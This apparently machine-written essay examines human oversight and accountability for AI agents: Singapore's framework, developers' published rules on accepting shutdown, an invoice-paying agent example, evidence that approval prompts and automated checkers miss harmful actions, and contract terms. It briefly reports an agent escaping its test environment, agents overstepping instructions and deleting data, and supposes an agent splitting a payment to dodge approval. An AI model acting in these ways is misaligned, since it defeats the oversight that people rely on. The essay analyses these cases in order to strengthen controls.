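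On Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's account, having a person approve each step is not sufficient for control, nor is it always necessary. A system could be under meaningful control with nobody watching, as long as it responds to the right reasons and someone who understands it is answerable for it. This makes the account useful for agents, which often work too fast for anyone to follow, but it is harder to turn into a test. Someone has to decide whose reasons count. When a bank screens payments for fraud, for example, the bank wants fewer fraud claims and the customer wants the payment to go through. The account also gives no threshold for how closely a system must follow those reasons, and a language model's behaviour in unfamiliar cases is difficult to predict.

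Mao, Keung and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Requirements Engineering for GenAI-Enabled Software*, offer a more practical procedure based on a similar idea. They argue that accountability requires at least one person who both has decisive control over a system's outcomes and understands them. A developer describes what the system does and each person's role, looks for places where responsibility is missing or unclear, and writes an oversight requirement for each such place. In their user study, experts gave the resulting requirements higher average scores than those from a standard method on six of seven measures. However, the participants were mostly students, and the researchers did not try the method on a real industrial project.

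### Singapore's framework for agents

Singapore's government launched a framework specifically for agents at Davos in January 2026, as MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) announced. IMDA revised it in May after feedback from more than 60 companies. It is guidance for organisations that deploy agents, whether they build them or buy them, and it has four parts:

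1. Assess the risks before deployment, and limit them through the agent's design.
2. Make people meaningfully accountable, by allocating responsibilities and choosing the points at which a person must approve.
3. Use technical controls, test the agent before release and monitor it afterwards.
4. Give users the information and training to use the agent responsibly.

IMDA distinguishes an agent's "action-space", meaning what its tools and permissions allow it to do, from its autonomy, meaning how far it can decide for itself how to reach a goal. A developer can restrict either. They could limit a coding agent's action-space by letting it search any file on its own but not change any, or limit its autonomy by letting it change files but requiring approval at every step.

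Human involvement also has four levels. At the first, a person approves every action. At the second, the agent needs approval for significant steps, such as any payment. At the third, it needs approval only for critical steps or failures, such as a payment above a set amount. At the fourth, a person observes and perhaps audits the work afterwards. IMDA does not recommend one level for everything because it considers continuous oversight of every agent impractical at scale. It suggests weighing factors such as how severe a mistake would be, whether anyone could reverse it, and what sensitive data and outside systems the agent can access.

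One of IMDA's case studies is Dayos, a software company that uses an agent to handle its internal IT requests. Dayos scored each type of request on how severe a mistake would be, how reversible it would be, and how feasible it was for a person to review each step. For about 60% of requests, such as password resets, the agent acts without an engineer, and a reviewer audits a sample every two weeks. For another 30%, the agent diagnoses the problem and proposes a fix, but an engineer must sign off. The agent does not work on the remaining 10%, which include security changes.

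This is a sensible way to divide the work, but Dayos may be too confident about its first tier. IMDA's case study describes every action in that tier as reversible, with no lasting damage from errors, yet the tier includes requests for access to systems. An engineer can withdraw access that the agent gave to the wrong person, but this does not recover confidential files that the person has already copied, and a review every two weeks may come too late. Developers assessing reversibility should consider the consequences of an action as well as the setting it changed.

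In its advice on OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant, IMDA recommends using several agents with narrow tasks instead of one "all-powerful" agent with unrestricted access. This limits the damage any single agent can do. But IMDA also warns that groups of agents can misunderstand one another or behave in ways that tests of each agent would not reveal. A developer who divides permissions among agents therefore has to test them together.

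In October 2026, Singapore's government released a starter kit for testing the tools agents use, the data they access and the decisions they make, as Chee (2026) reported in *Singapore launches new toolkit to help firms test AI agents*. The government may also go beyond guidance. CNA's *Singapore studying stronger safeguards for high-risk AI uses* (2026) reported the same month that it was considering tougher protections as systems become more autonomous.

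### What developers ask of the models themselves

Product controls are weaker if the model works around them. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) describes how an OpenAI agent escaped its testing environment in the summer of 2026 and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Model developers therefore also try to train models to accept limits, correction and shutdown, and some publish the behaviour they want.

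Microsoft's draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct, from September 2026, puts human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task. It requires a model to accept shutdown and to fail at a task rather than work around the rules. THE Journal reported in *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026) that Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training and planned for a revised version to guide development from 2027.

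OpenAI's Model Spec, as revised in late 2025, starts from a chain of command in which OpenAI's own rules come first, then the instructions of the company building a product, then the user's. A model may not treat self-preservation or evading shutdown as goals of its own. For long tasks, OpenAI wants the model to work within an agreed "scope of autonomy" that covers which smaller goals it may pursue, which side effects are acceptable, when it should pause for approval and when its permission to act expires.

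Anthropic's constitution, published in January 2026, asks Claude models to put a very high priority on not undermining legitimate human oversight, above even their broader ethical judgement if the two conflict. Claude may object and may refuse to take part in something it considers wrong, but it should not lie, sabotage work or try to escape to prevent people from correcting it or shutting it down. Anthropic's main argument is that training is imperfect, so a model could have bad values without anyone knowing, including the model itself. If such a model resisted correction whenever it felt sure it was right, oversight would fail in the cases it was meant for.

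All three companies want models to accept being stopped, but they differ more in the rules surrounding that one. OpenAI's scope of autonomy is the most useful to a product developer because each part corresponds to something a product can display or enforce. Microsoft's rule about failing a task is the easiest to check, since a tester can block the permitted route and see whether the model tries another. Anthropic draws the sharpest distinction between refusing a task and resisting being stopped. This matters to the bank, which can tolerate an assistant that declines to freeze an account but not one that keeps freezing accounts after staff have told it to stop.

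Under Anthropic's approach, the model will defer to the people in charge even when they are wrong and it is right, a drawback the company acknowledges. This seems acceptable while nobody can reliably check a model's values, but it makes the legitimacy of the people in charge very important.

These documents describe how developers want a model to behave, but the model may not behave that way. A product developer should therefore build limits and stop controls that work even when the model misbehaves, and treat its good behaviour as a backup.

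### An agent that pays invoices

Consider a furniture maker that receives 600 invoices a month. It buys an agent that reads each invoice, compares it with the firm's orders and delivery records, and pays it from the firm's bank account. The finance manager wants to save her accountant's time without letting software empty the account. She and the product developer agree on these rules:

| Invoice | What the agent may do | What people do |
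|---|---|---|
| Known supplier, matches an order and a delivery, up to €1,000 | Schedule payment for the next afternoon | The accountant reads the list each morning and can cancel any item |
| Known supplier, matches, above €1,000 and up to €10,000 | Prepare the payment | The accountant approves or refuses it |
| Known supplier, matches, above €10,000 | Prepare the payment | The accountant and the finance manager both approve it |
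| New supplier, changed bank details or no match, any amount | Flag the problem | An employee checks with the supplier, using a phone number already on file |
| Any payment the firm cannot hold overnight | Nothing | An employee makes the payment |

If 480 of the invoices fall under the first rule, 120 are left for people, or about six per working day. The accountant can look at six invoices properly. With a limit of €100 instead of €1,000, she might have twenty or more a day and start approving them without reading. (How well people review such requests is a question for the evidence on oversight.)

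A limit on each payment is not enough. Suppose a fault in the matching makes the agent pay the same €900 invoice repeatedly. Every payment is under €1,000, so the first rule would allow them all. The developer therefore also caps what the agent can pay each supplier without approval at €3,000 a week. Three payments come to €2,700, and a fourth would bring the total to €3,600, so the system blocks it. A separate cap of €12,000 a day covers all suppliers together, in case the fault affects many of them.

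The holding period makes even those three payments reversible. The accountant sees three identical lines the next morning and cancels two of them before any money moves. If she misses them, the firm has overpaid a regular supplier by €1,800, which it can probably recover with a phone call or set against the next order. If the money went to a stranger's account, the firm might lose all of it. That is why even a €50 invoice goes to a person when the bank details have changed.

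The payment software enforces these limits. An invoice comes from outside the firm and may contain text meant to manipulate the agent, but that text cannot raise a cap that the agent has no permission to change. The agent also cannot edit the list of approved suppliers. The finance manager needs a second person's agreement to change any of the rules, and the system logs each change and approval.

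When the accountant presses stop, the agent loses access to the payment system and all scheduled payments freeze. She gets a list of the payments already sent, the payments that were waiting and the invoices nobody has dealt with. Staff then pay the urgent invoices by hand. Without the list, she would be unsure whom the firm had paid and might hesitate to stop the agent.

The model's own behaviour matters when following the rules would leave a task unfinished. If nobody is available to approve an invoice for €1,300, an agent could try to avoid the need for approval by making two payments of €650. It should instead report that the invoice is waiting, as Microsoft's rule about failing a task would require. The developer should test how the agent handles such cases before release and, whatever the results, have the payment software reject a second payment on the same invoice.

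In Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's terms, the agent should track the firm's reasons for paying, which are to pay what it owes, once, to the right supplier and on time. The outcomes should trace to the finance manager, who chose the limits, so she has to know what information the agent lacks. For example, it can confirm that a load of timber arrived, but it can't detect that half the planks were warped unless someone records it.

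Article 14 doesn't require any of these features, even after December 2027, because paying a company's invoices is not on the Annex III list. The furniture maker has to ask for them before buying the product, and it should test the stop button on a few small payments before connecting the agent to its main account.

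## Does human oversight work in practice?

The furniture maker's rules protect its bank account only if the accountant notices incorrect invoices. Research on people in similar positions suggests that she will miss many of them. How many she misses depends largely on how often she has to check and what information she can see when she does.

### Ben Green's two objections

Many laws assume that human oversight works. Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, examined 41 policy documents from around the world, more than half of them laws or bills. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by machines, fourteen stress human discretion, and seven call for "meaningful" human involvement. Green uses oversight to mean a person's judgement at the moment a system produces a particular output, as when a judge sees a defendant's risk score and decides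 whether to release them before trial.

Green first objects that people mostly can't do what these policies ask of them. An agency can easily get around a rule against "solely" automated decisions by paying somebody to click through the results. When people do have discretion, they often use it badly. Judges in several parts of the United States overrode recommendations to release defendants, which pushed detention rates up, and they were often harsher on Black defendants than on white defendants with the same score. Police officers in London instead trusted a facial recognition system too much, judging its matches to be correct at three times the true rate.

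No policy in the survey defines "meaningful" oversight, but Green draws three conditions from them: the overseer must be able to disagree with the system, understand it, and weigh everything relevant instead of relying on its advice. Most judges and officials can already disagree. Explanations of the system often fail to improve their decisions and can make people trust bad advice more. People also continue to rely on the advice even after training and explicit instructions to check it.

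An agency adopts an algorithm because it predicts better than the staff do, but then asks the same staff to judge its predictions, which is harder than the job they had before.

The second objection is that if oversight doesn't catch errors, requiring it mainly makes a flawed system look acceptable. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consult COMPAS, a score for how likely a defendant is to be arrested again, as long as they kept their discretion. It upheld one man's sentence on the grounds that the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. But the score is only useful if it changes some sentences, and then its errors matter. Green thinks the court should have asked whether the score was good enough to use at all.

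This argument is strongest for predictions, where the overseer has no better way than the machine to tell what will happen. It applies less well to agents, because an overseer knows what she wanted the agent to do. An employee may be worse than an agent at writing code, but she can still recognize that deleting the customer database was not what she wanted.

### Automation bias

Automation bias, which overseers should stay aware of under Article 14, makes people scrutinise something less because an automated system has already dealt with it. This leads to errors of omission, in which people fail to act because the system gave no alert. At the bank, an employee might overlook an obvious theft because the loan assistant hadn't flagged the account. It also leads to errors of commission, in which people follow wrong advice, for example by upholding a freeze when the customer's file shows that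 the card was never lost.

*When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) describes a much-cited review by Parasuraman and Manzey that covered aviation, medicine and the military and traced the problem to how people allocate attention. People have limited attention, so they direct it where they expect trouble. When a system is right 99 times in 100, looking elsewhere is nearly always sensible, which makes the habit hard to break.

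Some of the experiments probably exaggerate the effect. Among the studies collected for *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025), nine found automation bias and four did not. Five of the nine used paid online workers on tasks in which they had no stake, such as guessing whether a criminal would reoffend. All four studies that found no bias tested experts on tasks from their own field, and the other studies that tested experts this way found much weaker bias. The accountant knows her suppliers and would have to explain an overpayment, so she should do better than an online worker paid a few cents per answer.

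Expertise helps, but experts still miss many errors. *EduPanel* (2026) tested experts on the output of an AI system that rates teaching videos, in which researchers had planted errors. The experts caught 44% of the errors and wrongly objected to 10% of the correct ratings. They caught 40% of the errors where the AI had overlooked something and 51% of those where it had reported something that wasn't there. Scientists checking other scientists' work do no better. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) describes a trial in which 203 peer reviewers found about a third of ten major errors in a paper, and another in which 522 reviewers found an average of 2.6 out of nine. Short training courses helped only modestly.

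### The moral crumple zone

When overseers miss something, people tend to blame them. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how the human operator nearest to an automated system may take the blame for a failure they had little power to prevent, which protects the technology's reputation. The name comes from the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the driver.

One of Elish's cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the sensors that measure airspeed, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots suddenly had to fly the plane themselves. The two younger pilots had spent most of their careers monitoring automated aircraft. One of them pulled the nose up, which is the wrong response to a stall. The angle became so extreme that the computer treated its readings as invalid and stopped the stall warning.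 Whenever a pilot correctly lowered the nose, the warning came back.

American headlines focused on the pilots. Airbus already knew that ice could block these sensors and had begun replacing them, but this aircraft still had the old ones. Elish accepts that the crew made mistakes, but objects that "human error" nearly always refers to the operator's error rather than the designer's.

Green describes a similar case in Detroit, where police arrested the wrong man after a false facial recognition match. The police chief blamed "sloppy, sloppy investigative work", and all three companies behind the system blamed the people using it. Yet the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time, and the department's leaders had chosen to use it.

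Operators do not always take the blame. In the 1980s, a radiotherapy machine called the Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses while its display indicated that no dose had been delivered. The press blamed the computer, and patients sued the manufacturer. Elish points out that the technicians could not have known about the fault, and that investigators had already found the cause when the story broke.

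A product that gives its operator partial information and a button to press makes her easier to blame than if she had neither. If one of the bank employee's 300 daily approvals ruins a small business, her name will be beside that freeze in the log, which probably won't show that she had ten seconds to decide.

### How people supervise agents

The developers Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed in the summer of 2025 were close to ideal overseers. Most had at least seven years of programming experience and used agents daily. Even so, they rarely watched an agent while it worked, and they relied on four shortcuts when they reviewed the result. They assumed the agent had followed its plan, took passing tests as proof that the code was right, skimmed for anything odd, and trusted the agent on subjects they didn't know. One developer shipped a feature in a programming language they hadn't known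 a month earlier, after reviewing every line and finding that the code "looked legit".

Some of these shortcuts are reasonable, since good tests catch things that tired readers miss. One developer, who worked on a large shared system, did read and approve every line. The shortcuts are risky when the agent also wrote the tests, or when reviewers trust the code more because they are less able to judge it. The interviews don't measure how many errors got through, and these developers mostly gave their agents small tasks.

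Watching an agent more closely is difficult. In *Understanding User Experiences of Computer Use Agents* (2025), seven participants missed quick actions, such as adding an item to a shopping cart, and could not accurately recall what the agent had done. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), eight people said they looked back and forth between the agent's written plan and the web page it was using, and often missed actions because the screen changed so fast.

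The usual alternative is for the agent to stop and ask the user for approval. Of the 16 participants in *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), three said they read such prompts carefully and 13 used "Always Allow" just to get rid of them. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) covers 290 reports of agents damaging files, and weak user review contributed to the damage in 105 of them. In 80 reports, the user had switched prompts off, often because they would otherwise have faced hundreds per session. In 31, the prompt had not made clear what the user was approving. For example, a request to run setup.py looks routine, but approving it lets the agent run whatever code the file contains.

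The largest body of data comes from Anthropic, whose coding agent, Claude Code, originally asked for permission before running commands or changing files. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of these requests. Most requests are harmless, so even a perfect reviewer would approve nearly all of them. The relevant measure is the share of harmful requests that users refuse.

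Anthropic tried to measure how well human oversight works with 1,053 paid testers, who worked on coding tasks without knowing what the study was about. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced one permission request with an obviously dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Early in a session about 17% refused, but after 50 or more requests about 5% did.

The result is open to doubt because Anthropic published it to justify replacing manual approval with an automated check, and because the testers were not working on their own projects and had nothing to lose. A developer guarding her company's live database would surely do better than 13.6%. The decline over the session is harder to dismiss, because the testers had equally little at stake throughout.

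### Four hundred requests a day

Suppose the software firm behind the bank's loan assistant uses coding agents that make 400 requests for approval a day, and each takes 20 seconds to check. Checking them all takes about 2.2 hours a day. If one request in 1,000 is harmful and reviewers catch 60% of the harmful ones, they let one through about every six days.

A catch rate of 60% is generous in view of the studies above. Keeping everything else the same and changing only that number gives:

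| Share of harmful requests caught | Harmful actions let through in 100 days | Average gap between them |
|---|---|---|
| 0% (no review) | 40 | 2.5 days |
| 5% (Anthropic's testers after 50 or more requests) | 38 | 2.6 days |
| 13.6% (Anthropic's testers overall) | 35 | 2.9 days |
| 44% (the experts in *EduPanel*) | 22 | 4.5 days |
| 60% | 16 | 6.3 days |
| 90% | 4 | 25 days |

Review by tired people is barely worth the time it takes. At a catch rate of 5%, the firm spends 2.2 hours a day to lengthen the average gap from 2.5 days to 2.6. Raising the catch rate from 60% to 90%, however, makes the gap four times as long.

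Making harmful requests rarer also lengthens the gap between harmful actions that get through. If tighter permissions cut harmful requests from one in 1,000 to one in 10,000, a harmful action gets through every 62 days, even if reviewers catch only 60% of them. Without tighter permissions, reviewers would have to catch 96% to achieve the same result. The firm should therefore spend its first week limiting what the agent can do, before it works on who checks the agent.

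False alarms also matter. If the reviewers wrongly refused 10% of harmless requests, just as the experts in *EduPanel* wrongly rejected 10% of correct ratings, they would block 40 harmless requests a day and stop a harmful one about every four days, and their colleagues would soon ask them to be less strict.

### Asking less often

The obvious response is that 400 requests is too many. A good response should also leave someone in charge, which requires both the control and the understanding that Mao and colleagues call for.

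Some evidence suggests that people pay more attention to bigger questions. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users who approved 97% of the agent's individual requests rejected 39% of its plans. When users review a plan, they judge whether the agent is about to do what they want, which they know better than anyone. But people often reject a plan because they would prefer another approach, so the 39% rejection rate does not show that they would spot a dangerous step in a plan.

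Suppose the software firm sends its reviewers only the 40 riskiest requests each day, and that these include nine in ten of the harmful ones. In the same 2.2 hours, the reviewers can spend 200 seconds on each. If the extra time raises their catch rate to 85%, a harmful action gets through about every 11 days. If the rate stays at 60%, one gets through about every five days, which is worse than before, because nobody looks at the other 360 requests. The change reduces the number of harmful actions that get through only if the reviewers catch more than two-thirds of the harmful requests they see.

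Better prompts could improve human oversight. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) suggests that a prompt should show whether the user could recover from the action. Green mentions that asking reviewers for a preliminary decision before they see the machine's suggestion has improved results in experiments. According to research cited in *Trusting the Tool* (2026), explanations can also help when they make checking an answer much easier than working it out from scratch.

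Some users choose to approve fewer actions as they gain experience with an AI agent. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that newcomers to Claude Code let it run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newcomers. Anthropic takes this as a sign of active monitoring and argues that regulators should not require approval of every action.

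The conclusion seems right, but the interruptions are weak evidence for it. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%), and next most often because the agent was slow, stuck or excessive (17%). These interruptions were mostly steering, and we can't tell from them how often users failed to interrupt when they should have.

Sending a reviewer only 40 of 400 requests gives her real authority over those 40, but it moves authority over the other 360 to whoever wrote the rule that sorts them. Somebody is still in charge of those 360 if the rule's author understands what it lets through and can change it, but not if the rule came with the product and nobody at the firm has read it.

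### Letting software do the checking

Anthropic's answer was "auto mode", which became the default for many Claude Code users in August 2026. A second model examines each potentially risky action and either allows or blocks it. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that this model sees the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, so that the agent can't persuade it to make a bad decision. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the product goes back to asking a person.

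In Anthropic's experiment, the checker blocked 937 (89%) of the 1,053 dangerous commands. At that rate, the software firm would let through a harmful action about every 23 days, and nobody would have to spend 2.2 hours a day on approvals.

In the experiment, having both people and software check every command would have stopped hardly any more than software alone. A second check is useful when it catches what the first one misses, and bored testers clicking through prompts mostly didn't do that. They refused only six of the 116 commands that the software missed, so the two together would have stopped 943 instead of 937.

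The 89% may overstate how well the software works, since the researchers chose clearly dangerous commands and real cases are less clear. An earlier version missed about nine (17%) of 52 real actions in which the agent had overstepped its instructions. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the checker had detected the danger but wrongly classified it as something the user had agreed to. For example, a user who tells an agent to "clean up the PR" (a set of proposed code changes) has not agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. Anthropic describes the checker as arguably a step backwards for anyone who reviews every action carefully, and still recommends that users personally review high-stakes changes to live systems.

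AI reviewers also need the means to check the work they review. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) tested an AI reviewer that had to find planted errors in short financial briefs but could look up only one line of the company's accounts. The reviewer caught 32% of the errors, compared with the 15% it would have caught by choosing the line at random.

Whether a person keeps authority under this arrangement depends on what they do besides wait for exceptions. A manager who decides what the checker must always block, reads a sample of what it allowed and can switch the agent off is in charge, even though she sees few individual actions. An employee who receives only the cases the software couldn't resolve has little idea what it let through, yet she could easily be blamed if something goes wrong.

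### Showing first that it works

Green would require a government agency to justify using a system at all, and then to produce evidence that the proposed human oversight improves decisions, before adopting it. Usually, the system is adopted first and a human overseer is added. The agency would test the arrangement on ordinary people in a laboratory, then on the staff who would do the job, and keep monitoring them after launch. The public or an elected body would have to approve the plan before the agency could start. Green's model is Cambridge, Massachusetts, where city departments need the council's approval before they use surveillance technology.

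If the evidence shows that people can't oversee the system, the agency must not rely on them to do so. It could let a well-tested system make routine decisions almost alone, but it should not use a system nobody can trust for decisions that need real discretion. Authority then rests with the agency's leaders, who made the choice, have to defend it, and could no longer blame an overseer who lacked the power to prevent harm.

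A private company has no city council, so it is less clear who would approve such plans there. Models also change every few months, and a test of how well people oversee one version may be a poor guide to how well they will oversee the next. Green also accepts that even perfect oversight cannot justify a system whose purpose is unjust.

A company can easily run these tests. At 0.4 harmful requests a day, the software firm's reviewers would take 250 days to see 100 real ones, but the firm could plant 100 fake ones in a few weeks. The furniture maker could run a smaller test by mixing ten false invoices a month in with the real ones. If the accountant catches only four, the finance manager should change the agent's limits or give her fewer invoices to check before considering a reprimand.

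## How is responsibility shared between developers, deployers and users?

Suppose the accountant misses a false invoice and the agent pays it. She could have cancelled the payment, but the finance manager set the limits, a software firm wrote the code that matches invoices to orders, and a lab trained the model that read the invoice. Any one of them could have prevented the furniture maker's loss by doing better, so each can reasonably blame the other three.

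The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum warned in 1996 that computers would make such disputes common. She used an account of blame in which a person is to blame for a harm if they caused it by doing something faulty, and she described four barriers that make the cause or the fault hard to establish. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022), which Nissenbaum co-wrote, applied these barriers to machine learning.

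### Four barriers to accountability

The problem of "many hands" is that it is hard to find out who is to blame when a large group made the product. The engineer whose code failed often isn't the person who decided to release it, and the code may depend on other companies' software and hardware. Machine learning also involves people who collect the data, define the task and choose between trained models. A firm that adapts an existing model builds on the work of many earlier makers. Cooper and colleagues still regard tracing a harm through these stages as a solvable technical problem.

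"Bugs" are a barrier to accountability because developers treat them as a natural hazard of software. Nissenbaum thought this let the industry present harm as the "consequence of a glorious technology for which we hold no one accountable". The excuse is stronger now than it was in 1996, since a statistical model will always get some cases wrong. But what counts as unavoidable changes over time. For example, computer scientists developed ways to reduce bias in predictions rather than accept it as a fact of life. When a lab calls the wrong loan fee a "hallucination", that doesn't show that nobody could have prevented the error.

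People also blame the computer, which Nissenbaum likened to blaming the bullet for a shooting. Cooper and colleagues give the example of a system that detects tumours with 94% accuracy. When it misses one, its engineers can reply that it is performing as promised. That reply treats the 6% error rate as unavoidable, although people decided to accept it.

The remaining barrier is "ownership without liability", in which companies claim strong rights over their software while disclaiming responsibility for what it does. A company's lawyers can write this into a contract, so it can happen even when nobody is confused about who is responsible.

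### Is there sometimes nobody to blame?

Nissenbaum's barriers make it hard to identify the people who are to blame, but Andreas Matthias argued in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that with some machines nobody is to blame.

The argument starts from the idea that people are responsible only for what they control. They control something when they know the relevant facts and can choose what to do. The manufacturer of an ordinary machine passes control to the operator through the manual, which explains what the machine will do. If a candle burns your house down while you are using it normally, you are responsible, but if it explodes, the manufacturer is, because candles are not supposed to explode.

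A machine that learns while it works fits neither half of this scheme. Matthias imagines an office lift that adapts to traffic and leaves an executive waiting for half an hour, so that he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer could not have predicted this, because the lift had changed its own settings after installation, and nobody in the building chose it either. Supervision does not solve the problem if the machine works too fast or uses more information than its supervisor has. Matthias thought society would keep using such machines and so would face a growing number of harms for which it could justly blame no one.

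The argument is weaker for most generative AI products than for the lift, because a lab usually trains a model and then leaves its weights unchanged until the next update, so it can test the same model that its customers will use. But it can't test every request, and *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) extends the argument to agents on the grounds that developers, deployers and users all lack complete control over them. Mao and colleagues use the term "proxy gap" for cases where an agent acts on a person's behalf but has enough autonomy to reduce that person's knowledge and control.

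Complete control seems too high a standard for responsibility. An employer doesn't completely control a new employee but is still responsible for sending him out in the van. Matthias concedes in a footnote that the manufacturer of the lift in his example might be responsible for selling it without a proper warning of its dangers. This is a large concession because somebody nearly always controls the decision to sell.

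Friedman, in *Responding to the (techno) Responsibility Gap(s)*, sorts philosophers into those who doubt that responsibility gaps exist, those who accept them without much concern, and those who think they matter. Tigard (2020) doubts that such gaps exist, arguing in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* that our practices of holding people responsible are flexible enough to cope with new technology. Kiener (2025) argues that AI produces an abundance of responsibility, with many people responsible for the same harm.

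Danaher, in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* (2022), accepts the gaps and welcomes some of them. Some choices are tragic because every option wrongs somebody, and making them is a heavy burden. Handing such a choice to a machine could spare people that burden, but only if we don't then look for a person to blame. This might suit a hospital deciding which of two patients gets the last bed. It offers little to the bank's customers, because quoting the right loan fee isn't a tragic choice.

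Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) distinguish four responsibility gaps. There may be nobody to blame, nobody who can explain their part in what happened, no official who can explain it to the public, or nobody who saw it as their job to prevent the harm. A company can close the last three gaps even when nobody is to blame. Even if the lift's manufacturer is not to blame for the missed meeting, it may still have to explain how the lift learns and give an engineer the job of looking out for stranded passengers.

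Kiener's view fits the false invoice best. The accountant, the manager, the software firm and the lab all contributed, and the hard part is deciding how much responsibility each bears. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (2026) describes Luciano Floridi's proposal to hold everyone who contributed fully responsible by default, whatever they intended, and to let them contest that responsibility. The paper objects that toolmakers deserve blame only if they could reasonably foresee the harm and had the power to prevent it.

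### How far along the chain a company can see

Foresight and power are both harder to have when the people involved work for different companies. Cobbe, Veale and Singh (2023) point out in *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains* that software vendors used to build other firms' components into a product and then ship it whole. Today, a software firm sends each customer's question to an AI lab's servers and gets an answer back, so the lab still controls part of the product after the sale. The chain of companies can also change from one request to the next. For example, a service that detects a face in a video may call a second company's service to identify the face and a third company's to raise an alarm.

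Cobbe and colleagues call the point beyond which a company cannot see its supply chain the "accountability horizon". It is often only one or two steps away, so perhaps nobody knows enough about both the lab's training and the bank's use of the model to assess the risks properly. This is a problem for the many laws and codes that rely on risk assessments.

*Position is Power* (2025) describes a small version of the problem. Each company in a chain can add standing instructions to a model but sees only its own. Suppose the software firm tells the loan assistant to keep its answers under fifty words, and the bank tells it always to mention the current special offer. The assistant may then leave out the warning about the early repayment fee, although neither company wanted that. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) recognises that some risks arise only from such interactions, and would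 divide responsibility according to each party's contribution, knowledge, control and capacity to prevent harm.

The law can easily divide responsibility differently. Cobbe and colleagues criticised the draft AI Act because it would have made a company that put a system to a new, high-risk use responsible for how somebody else had trained it, even though the company could neither check nor change that training. Article 25 of the final Act partly meets this objection. It requires the original provider to give the company information and technical help, unless the provider had clearly ruled out turning its system into a high-risk one, which it can do with one sentence in a contract.

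Engineers' attitudes also weaken accountability in the supply chain. Widder and Nafus (2022), in *Dislocated Accountabilities in the AI Supply Chain*, interviewed 27 people who build AI in companies, universities and open-source projects. The interviewees readily acknowledged that AI could do harm, but nearly always thought someone else in the chain should deal with it. One compared his work to making the equipment that makes pipes, and didn't see how he could stop a buyer from using it to make gun barrels. Another, who built translation demos from existing components, left biased translations to whichever client deployed the final service. A technical lead whose company sold virtual-reality products to defence clients was relieved that programme managers kept him away from the users.

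Widder and Nafus trace this partly to modularity, the practice of dividing software into self-contained parts so that an engineer can work on one without knowing the details of the rest. Modularity helps engineers write software but makes it harder for them to notice who might get hurt. We can't tell from 27 interviews how common the attitude is, and they took place before ChatGPT came out. But the engineers who worked closest to a finished product saw more they could do. For example, the technical lead's company checked its customers before selling to them. Researchers still know little about who supplies whom, according to *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026), so it is hard to say how many companies could do the same.

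### What coding tools' terms place on users

Contracts for AI coding tools commonly say that users own the code the tool writes, or at least receive whatever rights the company had in it, and are responsible for the consequences. *Accountable Agents in Software Engineering* (Treude, 2026) compared 14 legal documents for nine of these tools, using the versions online in February 2026. Two researchers read the documents independently and sorted the clauses by subject.

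| Company or tool | What the terms place on the user |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | Checking output for accuracy, with human review where appropriate |
| GitHub Copilot | Making sure that suggestions break no law and infringe nobody's rights |
| Anthropic | Use at the user's own risk, with the company's total liability capped at $100 or what the user paid, whichever is greater |
| Replit | Covering Replit's losses from the user's use of the platform |
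| Cursor | Defending its maker, Anysphere, against claims over unauthorised use, broken laws or content the user submitted |
| JetBrains | Defending and compensating JetBrains for claims over inputs and outputs |

Under a cap like Anthropic's, a freelance programmer who paid $60 and lost $50,000 could recover at most $100. OpenAI protects business customers against claims over output, but not if they switched off or ignored the relevant safety features. That condition is reasonable because it rewards customers for using the safeguards they have.

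The sample is small and mixes consumer terms with business ones, and Amazon's only entry is a service-level agreement from 2023. Terms of service also don't settle what the law requires. Cobbe and colleagues note that cloud companies often describe themselves in contracts as mere "processors" of personal data, acting on a customer's instructions, while the EU's Court of Justice looks at who actually has influence. And a contract binds only those who accept it, so a stranger whose medical records are leaked by an agent's code has not agreed to bear that risk.

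The usual terms made sense when a tool suggested a line of code and a programmer accepted or rejected it, but less so when an agent changes forty files at once. The evidence on oversight suggests that the user won't do the checking the contract assumes. Anthropic's terms expressly cover "Actions" such as manipulating software, so the company had considered agents and still left the risk with the user. Treude would instead divide responsibility by stage, separately identifying who started a task, approved the plan, carried it out and released the result.

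### Four reasons to hold the developer responsible

A contract mostly reflects who had the stronger bargaining position. There are four better reasons for making a developer answer for a harm: it controls the design, it can foresee the harm, it can prevent the harm most cheaply, and it profits from the product. They don't always agree, as three invented cases show:

- A mother asks a general chatbot how much of a medicine to give her child, and the dose it suggests is too high.
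- A man uses an image generator to turn a colleague's holiday photo into a sexual picture.
- A travel agency gives an email agent full administrator rights over its booking system, and the agent deletes 200 real bookings that it takes for duplicates.

| Reason | Wrong dose | Abusive picture | Deleted bookings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control of the design | Developer | Developer, though the user chose the harm | Product developer for the options, agency for the settings |
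| Foresight | Developer | User, and the developer for this general kind of misuse | Both |
| Cheapest prevention | Developer | User, but he is unwilling, so the developer | Agency, if the product offers narrower rights |
| Profit | Developer | Developer | Both |

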